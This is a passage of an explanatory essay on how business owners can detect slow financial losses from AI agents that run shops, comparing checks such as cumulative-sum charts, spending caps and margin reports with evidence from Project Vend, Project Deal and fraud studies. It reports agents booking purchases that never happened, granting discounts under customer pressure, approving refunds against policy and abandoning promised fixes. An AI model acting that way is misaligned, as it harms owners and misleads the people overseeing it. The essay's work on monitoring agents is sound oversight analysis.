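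Real daily profits are also not independent. An office is quiet on Fridays and nearly empty in late December, and several poor days in a row would look like a lasting fall. The owner could compare each Monday only with other Mondays, but collecting 100 of them takes almost two years. Charting weekly profit is simpler and removes the weekday pattern, but it delays any alarm until the end of a week.

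### What the other checks miss

The cumulative-sum chart also can't identify the cause of a lasting fall in profit that it detects. A customer moving away and a leaked discount code produce the same line. The other checks detect particular kinds of loss, and each misses some losses.

| Check | A loss it would probably catch | A loss it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each purchase | A $2,100 order for cubes | 50 cents off each of 40 sales |
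| Weekly cap on spending | Repeated orders of cup lids | Discounts, or sales lost to empty shelves |
| Comparing records with the bank | A purchase that never happened | A bad price, correctly recorded |
| Margin on each item | Hats sold for less than they cost | Duplicate stock, and refunds booked separately |
| Total of all concessions | Refunds replacing discounts | Bad purchases |
| Reviewing decisions in groups | Ten small orders to one supplier | A deadline the agent forgot |

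The most obvious improvement on a limit for single purchases is a cap on total spending. A weekly cap of $50 on delivery fees would have stopped Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, at the fifth of its ten orders. Luna's $100,000 limit is also a cap on total spending, but it covers the whole life of the store. The balance fell by $8,000 a month, and at that rate the store would reach the limit after about a year, with all the money gone.

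Spending caps also work poorly when sales rise, because a shop that suddenly sells twice as many drinks has to buy twice as many. And they don't detect lost revenue, whether it was lost to a discount or because Mona had stopped ordering fresh food.

Comparing the agent's records with bank statements catches a different set of errors. Vendo, the agent that Fortune's journalists tested, recorded items as bought when they were not, and a bank statement would have revealed the error. But if the agent sells $5 nuts for $3.50 and records the sale correctly, the statement and the records match. The statement also leaves out what the business owes customers, such as store credit and prepaid coffees.

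*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) put 11 models in charge of a lending company's finances for 132 months in a simulation called EnterpriseArena. When a model checks the cash balance, it gets a single number and no explanation of what changed it. To get an accurate picture of profits and debts, the model has to close the books, which uses up its one action for the month, so it cannot also try to raise money.

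Only 16% of the runs reached the end without running out of cash. Some failures may have come from badly timed borrowing rather than out-of-date books, so the figure doesn't measure the value of regular accounts. It does suggest that the agent running a business is poorly suited to watching its finances. An accountant or a separate program can close the books without giving up other work.

The financial records can also become less accurate over time. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a 2025 test that used a year of financial data from a real software company. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Errors then compounded until the balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. These errors misstated the balances without losing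 money, and newer models may do better. However, if an owner lets the agent keep its own books, similar errors could make daily profit look steady while it is actually falling.

A report of the margin on each item is easy to produce and would have revealed several of the shops' losses, including those on Anthropic's branded hats. It also shows the effect of the loyal-customer discounts, which a rule against selling below cost allows. If every regular pays $5.50 for the nuts instead of $7, the average margin drops from 29% to 9%. The report is less useful for a shop like Claudius's, which took many special orders, because an item that sells only once has no usual margin to compare with.

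All concessions should be added into one total, in dollars and as a share of sales, because an agent may replace one kind with another, as happened in the second phase of Project Vend. An unusually low total is also worth checking, because an agent that stops paying valid refunds, as some models did in simulation, would appear to have solved the problem.

Reviewing decisions in groups comes closest to answering Kahn's argument about small choices. Instead of approving 600 discounts one at a time, the owner sees them together and decides whether to give up $900 this month. This takes far less time than 600 separate reviews and gives the owner a better question to answer. However, the grouping affects which losses are visible. Sorting by supplier would have exposed Mona's ten orders but might have hidden Luna's scented candles if they came from several makers, while sorting by product type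 would have exposed the candles but might have hidden Mona's orders.

Grouping decisions also leaves out actions the agent never took, such as the orders Mona didn't place before the deadlines. To catch these, the owner would need a second list of what should have happened, such as a bread order every weekday, which software could compare with the record of decisions.

Detecting a loss doesn't help if the alarm goes only to the agent. Claudius planned to end discount codes but dropped the plan within days, and it would have agreed with a warning from a chart and then failed to follow through in the same way. It would be safer for the software to block new discount codes until a person has looked at the total. This would also stop the loss from growing if the person is slow to reply.

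### Deals that seemed fair

All these checks compare the agent's results with something the owner can see, such as a past average or a supplier's invoice. They can't detect the loss when a better agent would have got a better price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this kind of loss.

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a marketplace for 69 employee volunteers in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted items on Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The employees later met to exchange the goods.

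Anthropic ran the marketplace four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The participants did not know this.

The agents in the real run made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, and the deals were worth just over $4,000 in total. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. He found out at the exchange, much as the baristas in Stockholm did about the napkins.

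In the mixed runs, people with an Opus agent each completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

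Anthropic notes in a footnote to the price estimates that agents chose their own trading partners, so part of Opus's gain may have come from finding keener buyers rather than haggling better. The result is the same for the person paying. Anthropic sells both models and charges more for Opus, so it has a reason to welcome this finding, although it published the method and the statistical tests.

People barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their whole set of trades from each run. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

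With only 28 people, though, the ranking can't rule out that many sensed a difference. They also ranked different collections of goods, and someone might reasonably prefer a cheap book they wanted to a good price on something they didn't want. The fairness ratings are better evidence, because they concern individual deals and the two averages are almost identical.

Participants would have had little reason to notice the loss. They took part in about five deals each on average, so at roughly $2.50 a deal, the weaker agent would have cost each person around $13 over the week. Each deal was at a price the person had said was acceptable, and they had no record of what a better agent would have got, such as $65 for the bike.

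Anthropic could see the difference because it had run the same market with different models. An ordinary customer sees only one price from one agent, but a company with many similar purchases could run a similar test by giving a random tenth of them to another model, or to a person, and comparing the prices. Better instructions are not an obvious substitute, because telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices those sellers had initially asked for.

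### From the shops to ordinary companies

The shops were unusually easy to watch. A screen on the café's wall showed how much money was left, and baristas put Mona's mistakes on a shelf. Anthropic's employees could read Claudius's conversations on Slack. Reporters visited, counted candles and asked about the balance. Andon Labs had also published posts about its agents' failures. A company that uses an agent to approve refunds or reorder stock usually gets none of this attention, and the loss is a tiny share of its total costs.

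Other differences favour the ordinary company. Its customers are less likely to spend hours trying to get a free PlayStation. Its agent probably has a price list and one narrow task instead of a business to run, and its checkout already rejects invented discount codes. If the company has traded for years, it also knows what a normal week looks like. The cumulative-sum chart needs that baseline, and a new shop doesn't have one. The amounts lost in the trials are therefore a poor guide to what an agent would lose elsewhere. The kinds of mistake probably carry over better, because an agent can forget an order or grant one more polite request in any setting.

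There is no well-known case from 2025 or 2026 in which a company measured a slow loss from an agent in everyday use, though a less prominent report may describe one. Companies have little reason to publish such figures, and the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that a drinks maker's AI system didn't recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which led to hundreds of thousands of surplus units. It also relays an IBM executive's account of a customer service agent that approved refunds against company policy.

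Either case could be a slow loss. The drinks maker's case sounds more like one misunderstanding repeated many times, as in the worst runs of the vending simulation. Without amounts and dates, we can't tell how long the losses went on or how much of the money a daily check would have saved.

Public collections of AI incidents are unlikely to capture slow losses. The OECD's incident monitor links each entry to news articles. Its entry *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* lists a loss of more than $1,000, and it exists because journalists wrote about a trial in which some of them had taken part. If a company loses $20 a day on refunds, there is no single event to report, so journalists may never write about it.

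Employee fraud is probably the best-measured comparison. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Half had gone on for at least 12 months before anyone detected them. Cases involving false refunds and cancelled sales at the till, which resemble an agent's concessions, had a median loss of $14,000, and the losses grew by about $1,200 a month, or $40 a day.

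On the example chart, a fall of $40 a day raises an alarm in about a week. The same fall is harder to detect in a large shop, where daily profit varies more. If daily profit varied by $400 instead of $40, and the owner scaled up the allowance and threshold to match, the chart would take about 78 days to raise an alarm and would give a false alarm every 142 days. A chart of refunds alone would raise an alarm much sooner.

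Tips led to the discovery of 43% of these frauds, and more than half the tips came from employees. No other method accounted for more than 15% of discoveries, and automated monitoring accounted for at most 5%. But active detection methods found fraud sooner. Frauds discovered through account reconciliation, automated monitoring or surveillance had typically lasted six to eight months, compared with 12 months for those discovered through a tip.

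The comparison is imperfect, partly because ACFE can count only frauds that somebody discovered. Also, 89% of the cases involved some form of concealment, whereas Claudius gave its discounts openly on Slack. An agent's messages and purchases normally leave a log, so its losses should be easier to trace once someone looks.

It may be harder to get someone to look. A company that replaces clerks with an agent loses the colleagues who would have reported something odd. Customers supplied 21% of the tips about fraud, but a customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to report it.

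A large company could make up for this because it has more sales to compare. Suppose it randomly assigns half of its refund requests or discount decisions to staff and the rest to the agent. If the amount it earns per sale has a standard deviation of $4, it needs about 1,000 sales in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50-cent difference at the usual significance level. A shop with 40 sales a day would take 50 days to collect them and would lose about $500 on the agent's half in the meantime. A chain with 10,000 sales a day would need only a fifth of a day's sales.
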